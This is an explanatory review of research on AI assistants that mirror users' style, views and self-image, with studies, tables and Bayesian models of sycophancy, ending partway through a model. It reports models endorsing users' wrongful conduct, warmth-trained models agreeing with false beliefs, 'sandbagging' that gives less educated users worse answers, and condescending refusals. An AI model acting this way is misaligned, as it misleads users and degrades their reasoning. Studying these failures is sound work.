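# AI assistants that mirror a user's style and views, and what this does to the user's reasoning

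## What mirroring a user means and why designers want it

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mirror their users, which means they adapt their replies to match a user's manner, opinions or self-image. An assistant may pick up a user's slang, lean toward the user's politics, or describe the user in terms the user would like to hear. Psychologists studied mirroring between people for decades before it was studied in software, and they mostly found that it helped conversation. The worry with assistants is that mirroring affects reasoning, because someone who keeps hearing their own views repeated in a friendly voice may grow surer of them without having learned anything.

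A user might type on a Friday, about a colleague, "ugh maya hasn't answered me since monday lol, she def can't stand me". The message has a style (lower case, slang, a laugh to soften the complaint) and makes a claim, that Maya's silence proves she dislikes the user. An assistant can choose whether to match the style and, separately, whether to accept or dispute the claim.

| | Agrees | Disagrees |
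|---|---|---|
| Casual, like the user | "oof, four days?? yeah she's def not a fan lol" | "oof, four days is rough. could just be a horrible week tho, silence doesn't tell you much" |
| Formal, unlike the user | "Four days without a reply indicates that your colleague dislikes you." | "Silence alone does not establish dislike. Your colleague may be busy or may have overlooked the message." |

In each row, the tone stays the same while the verdict on Maya reverses. The casual reply still sounds friendly when it disagrees, and the formal reply still sounds impersonal when it agrees. People who complain that an assistant "just mirrors" them usually mean the casual reply that agrees, but an assistant can match a user's tone without agreeing, or agree without matching the tone.

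The table leaves out how the user sees themselves, perhaps as a perceptive person who was decent to Maya and got coldness in return. An assistant could add "you're so good at reading people" to any of the four replies. Even a reply that disagrees could say "you're good at reading people, so you know one quiet week isn't much to go on."

Researchers categorize mirroring in different ways. *Bytes of a Feather* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) separates how an assistant communicates, meaning its style and tone, from what it communicates, meaning its opinions and arguments. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as excessive mirroring by a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind these assistants. It defines agreement sycophancy as excessive mirroring of a user's positive self-image through overly agreeable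 or flattering replies, and perspective sycophancy as excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint. These names can mislead, because agreement sycophancy concerns the user's image as a good and sensible person, while perspective sycophancy doesn't require explicit agreement. For example, a model that describes a news story from a conservative user's point of view may qualify even if it endorses nothing.

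Jain and colleagues concede that how much mirroring of a user's perspective is excessive depends on a normative judgment. A conservative who asks what conservatives think of a tax bill wants the conservative view, and there is nothing wrong with an assistant giving it.

### Convergence between speakers

Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and others have been building for about fifty years, is the most developed account of how people adapt to each other in talk. *Communication, context, and consequence*, a 1991 survey of the theory by Giles, Coupland and Coupland, describes convergence as a strategy by which people adapt to each other's communicative behaviour. Speakers converge in how fast they talk, how long they pause, how long they speak at a time, and how often they smile. They can also diverge. In an experiment by Bourhis and Giles, a very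 English-sounding speaker questioned Welsh people who were taking Welsh lessons, and at one point asked why they bothered with a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners broadened their Welsh accents in reply.

Giles and Ogay call communication a barometer of the social distance between people. According to the 1991 account, people usually close that distance because they want approval. Giles and colleagues cite evidence that people with a stronger need for approval converge more on a partner's loudness and pause length. Power also affects how much people converge. Foremen in Quebec converged more toward managers than toward workers, and salespeople in Taiwan converged more toward customers than customers did toward them. A commercial assistant is in roughly the salesperson's position, so one-way convergence toward the user is about what the theory predicts.

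Designers care about how mirroring affects the listener, so it matters even if the assistant has no wish for approval. Older studies of this effect look encouraging. *A new approach to the dynamics of speech*, an early statement of the theory, ties convergence to greater attraction, and also to predictability and mutual intelligibility, which make conversation easier. In one finding from the 1991 survey, slow and fast talkers rated a man as more intimate when he spoke to them at their own speed. Matching their speed also made them more likely to agree to volunteer their help, although it did not make his request any more reasonable.

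Convergence can also go wrong. Some nurses used baby talk with elderly patients regardless of what the patients could do. The capable ones found it demeaning, though some of the frailer ones found it comforting. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, include among the theory's principles that accommodation improves rapport and understanding when it is well judged and harms them when it is not. People may be more forgiving of machines. In a study they review, people rated robots that over-accommodated more favourably than robots that under-accommodated, perhaps because they saw over-accommodation as a sign of effort.

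### The chameleon effect

Much of this adaptation happens without anyone intending it. In *The Chameleon Effect*, Chartrand and Bargh (1999) gave that name to unconscious mimicry of another person's postures, mannerisms and expressions. In their first experiment, 35 students at New York University each described photographs with two strangers in turn, both of whom worked for the experimenters. One stranger rubbed their face throughout and the other kept shaking a foot. Recordings showed that the students rubbed their faces more beside the face-rubber and shook their feet more beside the foot-shaker, although the foot-shaking difference fell just short of statistical significance. When asked afterwards, no student mentioned noticing either habit.

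Chartrand and Bargh's second experiment tested how people respond to being copied, which is more relevant to AI assistants than how people copy others. In it, 72 students did the same photograph task with a woman working for the experimenters. She mirrored the posture and movements of 37 students for fifteen minutes and sat in a relaxed, neutral position with the other 35. With both groups she avoided eye contact and kept a straight face. On nine-point scales, the mimicked students rated her likability at 6.62 on average, compared with 5.91 in the control group, and the smoothness of the interaction at 6.76, compared with 6.02.

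So copying caused liking, which earlier work on posture and rapport mostly couldn't show because it only observed the two together. The effect is modest, about seven-tenths of a point in a small sample, and the assistants necessarily knew which students they were copying. *The chameleon effect as social glue* describes mimicry as expressing affiliation as well as creating it, so in ordinary life people who already get on will copy each other more.

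The photographs had no right answers, so the experiment could not have detected any change in how well the students judged things. An older study that Chartrand and Bargh review comes closer to testing this. In Dabbs's 1969 study, two participants interviewed a confederate, who copied the gestures of one of them. The copied interviewer liked the confederate no more than the other did, but thought him better informed and his ideas sounder. Chartrand and Bargh call the results equivocal, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that mirroring someone's manner may not be harmless, because it could affect how that person judges content.

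### Similarity and attraction

Accommodation theory's early explanation of why people like convergence came from the psychologist Donn Byrne's work on similarity-attraction, the idea that people tend to like and trust those who resemble them. In Byrne's experiments, which dealt largely with attitudes, people felt more drawn to someone who shared their opinions, and a favourable judgment from that person separately added to the attraction. Agreement and praise can therefore each earn liking without the other, which is a good reason to consider the user's opinions and self-image separately when asking what an assistant mirrors.

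In *Interpersonal attraction as a function of the accuracy of personal evaluations* (1969), each participant heard evaluations from four people, one for each combination of favourable or unfavourable with accurate or inaccurate. Participants preferred the favourable evaluators, but they also preferred the accurate ones. This suggests that a designer who gave up accuracy to make room for praise would lose some of users' liking for the assistant.

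Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford applied similarity-attraction to machines. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995), an experiment with 48 people showed that a minimal set of cues was enough to give a computer a dominant or submissive personality, and that people responded to it as they would to a similar human personality. Nass and Lee then tested computer-generated voices. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that listeners preferred speech whose personality matched their own, even when personality was irrelevant to what the voice was reading. It also reports that drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs.

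Eder and colleagues describe an online restaurant-ranking experiment in which dominant participants preferred a dominant system and submissive participants preferred a submissive one, but matching had no effect on persuasion.

These computer studies matched personality, which is part of manner, while Byrne's matched opinions. The word "similarity" covers both, so a designer who reads that similarity builds trust could reasonably plan an assistant that talks like the user, shares the user's opinions, or does both.

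### What designers expected

This research gave designers grounds to expect that a mirroring assistant would build rapport, win trust and make conversation easier. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, state the assumption that an AI that mirrors a user's phrasing should feel more like the user and so more personal. The usual measure of mirroring is language style matching (LSM), a score for how similar two texts are in their rates of function words such as pronouns and articles. People choose these words with little thought, so the score reflects style and depends little on subject. Between humans, higher scores are associated with rapport, mutual understanding and more stable relationships. These are correlations, and couples who get on may simply come to talk alike.

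Brandt and Wang cite studies in which a chatbot's alignment with its user made a task feel like less work, and others in which it made the chatbot seem more trustworthy, particularly to users with a considerate conversational style. Giles and Gardikiotis report that people tend to prefer personal assistants that adapt to their speed and habits of use. Some products depend on mirroring. An email tool that drafts messages on someone's behalf is of little use if the drafts sound like somebody else. OpenAI at one time instructed GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, to match the user's tone. Agreement, however, can result from the way companies train models, without any such instruction.

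Researchers also knew that mirroring could make a speaker more persuasive. In *Digital chameleons* (2005), Bailenson and Yee report an experiment in which people in virtual reality listened to a computer-controlled figure deliver an argument. The figure was more persuasive and made a better impression when it copied the listener's head movements after a four-second delay than when it replayed an earlier participant's movements. Listeners could not tell that it was copying them. The argument was the same in both conditions, so better reasons cannot explain any extra persuasion. The British Psychological Society reported that the researchers expected such mimics to become common, including in online chat, and suggested that people could use them to manipulate others.

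### What counts as a cost

Trusting an assistant helps a user when the assistant is right and hurts when it is wrong, so ratings of trust and liking cannot show whether mirroring damages a user's reasoning. Researchers have to measure the reasoning directly. Mirroring damages it if users' beliefs become less accurate, their confidence matches their accuracy less closely, or they search less for contrary evidence.

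Accuracy is the easiest to measure when questions have known answers. Researchers give people such questions, let some people consult a mirroring assistant, and count who ends up right. To measure overconfidence, they also need to record how sure people are of their answers. A user who is 90% sure of each of ten judgments like the one about Maya, and right about six, is overconfident by thirty percentage points. That gap can widen while accuracy stays the same, so researchers can't detect the change by counting right answers alone.

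Many questions people ask an assistant, especially about politics, have no established answer to score opinions against. Researchers then often resort to measuring attitude extremity, the distance of a stated opinion from the midpoint of a scale. On a seven-point scale, where the midpoint is 4, someone who moves from 5 to 7 has gone from an extremity of 1 to 3. This is the weakest of the measures because extreme opinions can be correct. Someone who moves to 7 on whether smoking causes cancer now has a more accurate opinion. A rise in extremity suggests harm only when nothing the person learned could justify it.

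Search is about what people do next. The user might ask whoever sits beside Maya if she has been off sick, or might close the laptop and brood. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people who used language models for political explanations searched more selectively, a pattern the researchers called a "generative echo chamber". Searching more narrowly can do harm even when the user's current belief is true, because the same habit will make it harder to notice when a later belief is false.

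By these measures, agreeing with a user does no harm when the user is right. If Maya has told half the office that she can't stand the user, then "yeah, she's not a fan" is correct. Greater certainty is likewise harmful only when the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose 20 of the user's 100 colleagues dislike the user, and people ignore a message for four days 60% of the time when they dislike the sender and 30% of the time otherwise. Then 12 of the 20 who dislike the user would go silent, and so would 24 of the other 80, so one in three silent colleagues dislikes the user. Maya's silence should therefore move the user from 20% sure that she dislikes them to 33% sure. A user who goes to 95% because the assistant warmly agreed has reasoned badly, since the assistant knew nothing about Maya beyond the user's own message. If the user then mentioned that Maya had answered everyone else on the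 thread, the figure should rise, and agreement might become the better reply.

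## How far language models copy a user's style, opinions and self-image

Researchers can measure mirroring without involving users. They give a model a message or part of a conversation, then compare its reply with what a person wrote at the same point, or with what the model writes when it has no information about the user. These tests can show how much models mirror and what makes them do it more, but not whether people reason worse after reading the replies.

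### Style

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) tested whether models pick up a partner's style by having them take over one side of existing conversations. After reading the first five turns, a model wrote the sixth and every second turn after that, while the other speaker's lines stayed unchanged. The conversations were 707 everyday dialogues from the DailyDialog collection, 1,000 conversations from film scripts and 1,000 interviews from the American radio network NPR. The sixteen models were four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, each in a pretrained version, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has also been trained to follow requests, as commercial assistants have.

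Blevins and colleagues compared each model reply with the human turn it replaced, which shows how much a person converged at that point in the conversation. They also compared each reply with a turn picked at random from the same collection, because any two English sentences share words like "the" and so look somewhat alike.

For length, the score is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the reply and of the turn before it. A 30-word reply to a 20-word message scores 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. Equal lengths score 1, and a 200-word reply to the same message scores only 0.18. Applied to the rates of nine classes of function words, the formula gives the LSM score. Two further measures count how many proper nouns the reply shares with the previous turn and what share of its words are new. Fewer new words mean closer copying.

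Sixteen models were each tested on three collections, giving 48 cases. The models matched the length of the previous turn significantly more closely than the original human speaker had in 30 cases (62.5%), and they reused more of the partner's words than the human did in 38 (79.2%). They exceeded the human less often on proper nouns (17 cases) and function words (10% to 56% of cases, depending on the class of word). The models nearly always showed more matching than the random turn, so they were clearly responding to the conversation.

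Models can match a partner's style more than humans do without matching it very closely, though, because the human scores are sometimes low. Characters in film scripts hardly converge at all, since one screenwriter writes both parts, and they score above the random-turn baseline on only one of nine classes of function words. Blevins and colleagues also capped replies at 40 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which alone would keep replies close to the length of a short turn. A model's score can even rise without any adaptation. The largest pretrained Llama tended to leave out quantifiers such as "some", and did so about equally often whether or not the partner had just used one. Most human turns contain no quantifier either, so the model matched them by default. In one dialogue, a customer says "I will take ten." The human florist offers to add "some baby's breath", while the model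 asks whether the customer wants the flowers delivered. The model gets the better score for quantifiers because its reply, like the customer's turn, contains none.

Instruction-tuned models generally converged less than pretrained ones, which matters more for assistants than the overall percentages do. The tuned Gemma models converged least, partly because they had their own patterns of word use. The largest used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47% of turns, regardless of how many the partner used. Proper nouns were the exception, as tuned models repeated names from the previous turn more than people did. These results suggest an assistant is more likely to repeat a name the user mentioned than to match the user's rate of pronouns.

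Models also copy some features of a user's writing and ignore others. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests for writing help in Chinese and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of skill, from 1 to 4 on five aspects of writing: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Then 34 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) each answered the same 5,000 requests. The models mostly did not copy misspellings or grammatical errors, but requests with weaker organisation or a poorer vocabulary got replies that were weaker in the same ways. A learner who asks for help with an email may therefore get back a correctly spelled draft that is as badly organised as the request. Another model scored the writing, and its scores for a set of learners' essays correlated only moderately (0.47) with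 the writers' known proficiency, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact sizes of the effects.

### Affirming what the user did

Copying a user's sentence length is different from telling them they did the right thing. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' actions, then tested in other experiments how such replies affect people. The researchers gave the models no information about the user beyond the message. Another model labelled each reply according to whether it explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly declined to endorse it, or did neither. The endorsement rate is the number of endorsing replies divided by the number that took an explicit stance.

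Cheng and colleagues used three sets of messages. The first held 3,027 requests for general advice, paired with answers from newspaper columnists or popular answers from the forum site Reddit. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and included only posts where the community agreed that the poster was in the wrong. The third held 6,560 statements that mentioned harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work for a university. Models endorsed the user's action in 51% of the forum posts and, on average, in 47% of the statements about harmful conduct on which they took a stance.

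The best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans, where the 49 is a difference in percentage points. The charts in the *Science* article label each model with its distance from the human baseline, which was 39% on general advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the figures behind this comparison. Humans endorsed the user 39.1% of the time, while the models ranged from 77.2% for Mistral-7B to 94.3% for DeepSeek and averaged about 87%, or 48 points above the humans. A 49% relative increase would have put the models at only about 58%. Stanford University (2026) applied the 49% to general advice and the forum posts together, where the gaps are 48 and 51 points. A ratio can't be calculated for the forum posts, because they were selected so that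 the human rate was zero. On general advice alone, models endorsed users about 2.2 times as often as people did.

These rates leave out most of the replies. Between 57% and 86% of a model's answers to the advice questions took no explicit stance, as did 69% of the human answers. Cheng and colleagues dropped them because human annotators could not reliably tell an implicit endorsement from a neutral reply. If the counts in the 2025 version are put back over all the replies, the comparison looks different:

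| Replies to general advice questions | Explicitly endorsed the user | Explicitly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 3% |

Qwen endorsed users no more often than people did, but it still scored 83% on the main measure because it hardly ever objected. None of the 11 models objected in more than about 7% of its replies, so the evidence that models rarely object is stronger than the evidence that they readily endorse users. On harmful statements, GPT-5 scored 57%, but it took an explicit stance on only 8% of them, so it explicitly endorsed about 4%. Cheng and colleagues reply that a neutral answer can work as an endorsement, for example when a model helps someone carry out a spiteful plan without comment. The models still score higher than humans when implicit endorsements are also counted.

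The 0% human baseline for the forum posts also slightly exaggerates the gap between models and people. Cheng and colleagues picked posts that the community had already condemned, and a fresh group of people would excuse some of those posters. They report that the result holds with other baselines, including the judgments of paid crowdworkers. Rates on these posts also varied widely by model, from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

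A model may have a high endorsement rate because it sides with whoever is asking or because it excuses everybody. To tell which, someone would have to give it the other party's account of the same quarrel and see whether it sides with that party too.

### What changes when the model has information about the user

Jain, Park and colleagues, who distinguished the two kinds of sycophancy described earlier, also tested how the message history that regular users build up affects an assistant. They recruited 38 students at American colleges to take their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent 90 messages each on average, and a typical history was about 34,000 tokens long.

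To measure agreement sycophancy, Jain and colleagues took ten posts from r/AmITheAsshole whose writers had been judged at fault, and rewrote them so that any student could plausibly have sent them. One ended with the question, "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" Five models answered each post without any context, then with a student's full conversations, and then with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives changes in percentage points, although the paper writes them with a percent sign.

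| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini and Claude look the least sycophantic when they have no history. With a memory profile, their sycophancy rates would reach roughly 75% and 69%, and GPT 5.1, which stayed near 41%, would be the least sycophantic of the five. Anyone who used a test without memory to choose a model for a product with memory would pick the wrong one.

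The null result for GPT 5.1 is good news because it shows that a model can read a profile of its user without becoming more agreeable. Jain and colleagues don't know why the profile had no effect, and they warn that another way of personalising replies might still have had one. GPT 5.1 was also the newest of the five models, released in November 2025, so the table is a poor guide to the rates of current models.

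The figures for Llama 4 Scout deserve less weight than the others because the model sometimes produced gibberish when given long histories, and Jain and colleagues had to discard 38% of its student conversations. They also tested histories filled with conversations between chatbots about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about any user. Sycophantic replies still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, not far from the rises with the students' own conversations. Some of what looks like adaptation to a person may just be an effect of long conversations.

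To test whether models mirror a user's political opinions, Jain and colleagues asked GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain a policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students rated how similar each explanation was to their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. On average, access to the conversations made no significant difference to the ratings for either model.

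Models' explanations matched a student's political views more closely when the models could infer those views. Jain and colleagues had each model guess the student's politics, and the student rated the guess from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. For each extra point of accuracy, the explanations moved closer to the student's views by 0.20 on the four-point scale for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Compared with no guess, a very accurate one was therefore associated with a shift of about 0.40 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini. This makes sense, since a model can't copy opinions it hasn't detected. However, the same students rated both the guesses and the explanations, so generous raters may have given higher scores to both.

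Many of these histories revealed the students' politics, even though the students mostly asked for help with things such as coursework and recipes. Students judged GPT 4.1 Mini's picture of their politics at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude's in 45%.

### Why models mirror

Some mirroring results from how language models work. A model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next from all the text so far, including the user's message. Blevins and colleagues suggest that models converge on a user's style because they learned to predict from whole documents, often by a single author, in which the second half sounds like the first. If so, a model answers "lol" with "lol" for much the same reason that it finishes a legal contract in legal English. A person may converge to win approval, but a model can produce similar text without any motive.

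This would explain copied style better than it explains the failure to object. Instruction tuning made models copy style less, but the models that Cheng and colleagues tested had all been instruction-tuned and still hardly ever told users they were wrong. The failure to object more likely comes from training on human preferences, in which people compare replies and a developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If people rate agreement highly, the model learns to agree.

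*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) studied models that endorsed misconceptions when the user seemed uneducated. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) showed that models often gave up correct factual answers when a user merely asked "Are you sure?" Discussing this work, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) says that raters may unintentionally reward warmth over correctness. Developers may also train models to be sycophantic on purpose. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, described developers doing this after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

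Memory is a third source, and it can carry a user's opinions and self-image from one conversation to the next. The table above suggests that most of a profile's effect comes from something other than the information in it. The profiles were drawn from the same conversations that the models read in full in the other condition, so they can hardly have contained more about the student. Yet Gemini's sycophantic replies rose by 45 points with the profile and by 12 with the full conversations. Only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the user's history. The gap could also arise because a profile condenses everything about the user into a few lines and leaves out unrelated material such as recipes. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Commercial memory systems may behave differently,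 and companies don't disclose how they build profiles or what they tell the model to do with them.

### What happens when developers train for warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether making a chatbot friendlier also makes it more likely to agree with users. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model and a Qwen model on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warmer versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all of which had checkable answers.

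The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, from starting error rates between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

The gap widened when Ibrahim and colleagues added false beliefs to the questions, for example by asking for the capital of France and then suggesting London. Both versions made more errors, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness but no false belief, the gap was 11.9 points, and it narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and then agrees.

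Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, and shorter replies tend to contain more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 6.99 points. In the most convincing check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warmth therefore seems to have caused the damage, since training on a new style was not enough to do so.

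Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama when users stated false beliefs.

The warmth in this experiment included empathy, informal language, words like "we" and "validating language". The experiment doesn't show which of these made the models more likely to validate users' mistakes, though that effect would be less surprising from training in validation than from training in informal language. The warm models also weren't mirroring users' manner, since they had learned to be warm with everyone, including brusque users. As far as this evidence goes, a model could still reply casually while disagreeing about Maya. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer, but leave open whether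 this would work.

Their result is evidence against the assumption that a developer can change a model's tone without changing its answers. They instructed GPT-4o to preserve the facts in every reply it rewrote, but the models trained on those replies still became less accurate.

### Users who seem less educated

A model could also adapt to a user by giving a worse answer to someone who seems unlikely to notice. Perez and colleagues reported this in 2022 in models that the public couldn't use, and called it "sandbagging". Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, looked for it in GPT-4, Claude Opus and the smallest Llama 3. They put a short biography of the user before each of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science questions, and varied the user's education, command of English and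 country. They compared the models' answers with those given without a biography.

On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. The effect was weaker on the science questions, where Claude got significantly more wrong for less educated users, but GPT-4's small decline could have been due to chance. Accuracy generally fell furthest for users who had little education and were also non-native speakers.

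Claude also refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography of the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and judged 44% of Claude's to less educated users condescending or mocking. In one, Claude said the question seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". In others, it parodied the dialect it apparently expected the user to speak, and one of these began "Well shucks". This is a kind of mirroring, similar to that of the nurses who used baby talk with patients who didn't need it.

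Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that both the training text and the human raters contributed. Raters who know little about a subject tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to confirm the misconceptions of less knowledgeable users. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. They also concede that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. Few people give a chatbot a paragraph about their schooling when they introduce themselves. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

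In the newer tests by Zhou and colleagues, the imagined users reveal their level of English only through their writing, not through biographies. Less fluent requests got worse answers. Each one-point improvement on one of the four-point scales went with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, which was rated on a five-point scale. Going from the bottom to the top of the most influential scale would therefore be worth about 0.42 points, as much as two tenfold increases in model size, each of which went with a gain of 0.21.

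Some of this has nothing to do with adapting to the user. A request that scores 1 for content is vague or off topic, and a person would answer it badly too. The effect of mechanics is harder to explain this way, because a misspelled request usually still contains everything the model needs. Yet mechanics was among the stronger influences on quality, and it still mattered when Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. Even in those pairs, a model may have misread a garbled sentence. Misreading can't explain the results with biographies, since every user in those tests asked exactly the same questions.

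## Formal models of a user whose own view is returned as evidence

A careful user might avoid being harmed by an assistant that rarely objects if they give its agreement the right weight. Two research groups examined this with mathematics and simulation. They modeled a user who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The user who went from 20% to 33% sure that Maya disliked them after four days of silence was following this rule. Real people reason less well, but if mirroring misleads even a perfect reasoner, laziness and wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation.

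### Examples generated from the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a biased way of choosing examples. Their user wants to know which of several hypotheses is true, mentions one of them to an assistant, and gets an example back. The derivation needs five symbols:

- h is any hypothesis the user is considering.
- d₀ is the evidence the user had before the conversation.
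- p(h | d₀) is the user's belief in h given that evidence.
- s is the hypothesis the user states. Users choose it at random in proportion to their beliefs, so someone who is one-third sure of a hypothesis states it a third of the time.
- d₁ is the assistant's first example, and p(d₁ | h) is how probable that example would be if h were true.

An unbiased assistant ignores s and takes its examples from the world. After n examples, the user's belief in h is proportional to

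p(h | d₀) × p(d₁ | h) × p(d₂ | h) × … × p(dₙ | h)

As n grows, the starting belief matters less, and the user comes to favor the hypothesis that best predicts the world's examples. If one of the hypotheses is exactly right, the user's belief in it approaches certainty.

A sycophantic assistant produces examples that would be typical if s were true, so it draws d₁ from p(d₁ | s). The user doesn't know this and updates as usual:

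p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / M(d₁)

Here M(d₁) is the probability the user gave to seeing d₁ at all, which is the sum of p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) over every hypothesis. To find the average belief of many such users, we need to know how often the assistant produces each example. A user states s with probability p(s | d₀), and the assistant then produces d₁ with probability p(d₁ | s). Adding up over every s gives the same sum as before, so d₁ turns up with probability M(d₁). The average belief in h is therefore

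sum over d₁ of M(d₁) × p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / M(d₁)

The two M(d₁) terms cancel. The probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to 1, which leaves p(h | d₀), the belief the users started with. The same argument applies to every later round. The examples come from the users' own beliefs, so they appear exactly as often as the users expected and, on average, give them no reason to change their minds.

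Suppose 900 users have each heard nothing from a colleague for four days and think there is a one-in-three chance that the colleague dislikes them. Each asks an assistant with access to the office's messages for an example of how the colleague writes to them. Colleagues who dislike someone are curt in 60% of their messages to that person, and other colleagues are curt in 30%. The assistant makes up a message to fit what the user said, without opening the real ones.

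| | Shown a curt message | Shown a friendly message |
|---|---|---|
| 300 users who said "she dislikes me" | 180 | 120 |
| 600 users who said "she doesn't" | 180 | 420 |
| Belief that she dislikes them, afterwards | 50% | 22% |

The 300 who said they were disliked have gone up to 39% on average, and the other 600 have gone down to 31%. Each group has moved toward what it said, but the average belief across all 900 is still one-third because the two movements cancel out.

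Over a long conversation, a third of the users become almost certain that their colleague dislikes them and two-thirds become almost certain of the opposite, whatever the colleagues really think. A user who keeps saying "she dislikes me" will typically see 12 curt messages in 20, which raises their belief that she does from 33% to 96%. If the assistant had shown them real messages from a colleague who bore them no ill will, about 6 in 20 would have been curt, and their belief would have fallen to 1%. A single example can go against the user's view, as it did for 120 of the 300, so users grow surer in many rounds but not in every round.

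The average stays the same only if users state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 900 stated the likelier one, "she doesn't", the average would drop to 31%, which is closer to the truth if the colleagues are friendly and further from it otherwise. The growth in certainty doesn't depend on this assumption, and Batista and Griffiths later tested this part of the result with volunteers in a number-guessing game.

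### An assistant that picks the pleasing fact

The assistant in that model is mildly sycophantic, since it includes as many unwelcome examples as the user's own hypothesis would predict. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a more sycophantic one. The paper was prompted by reports of people who developed outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

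The user wants to know whether H is 0 or 1, where 0 might mean that vaccines are dangerous and 1 that they are safe. The truth is 1, and the user starts out giving each answer a 50% chance. In each round the user states one of the two views, picking each with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The assistant privately looks up two facts, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the false view with probability 2/5. It then reports one fact, and the user updates their belief. With probability π the assistant chooses its report to please the user, and otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A "naive" user assumes that the assistant always picks at random and reports truthfully.

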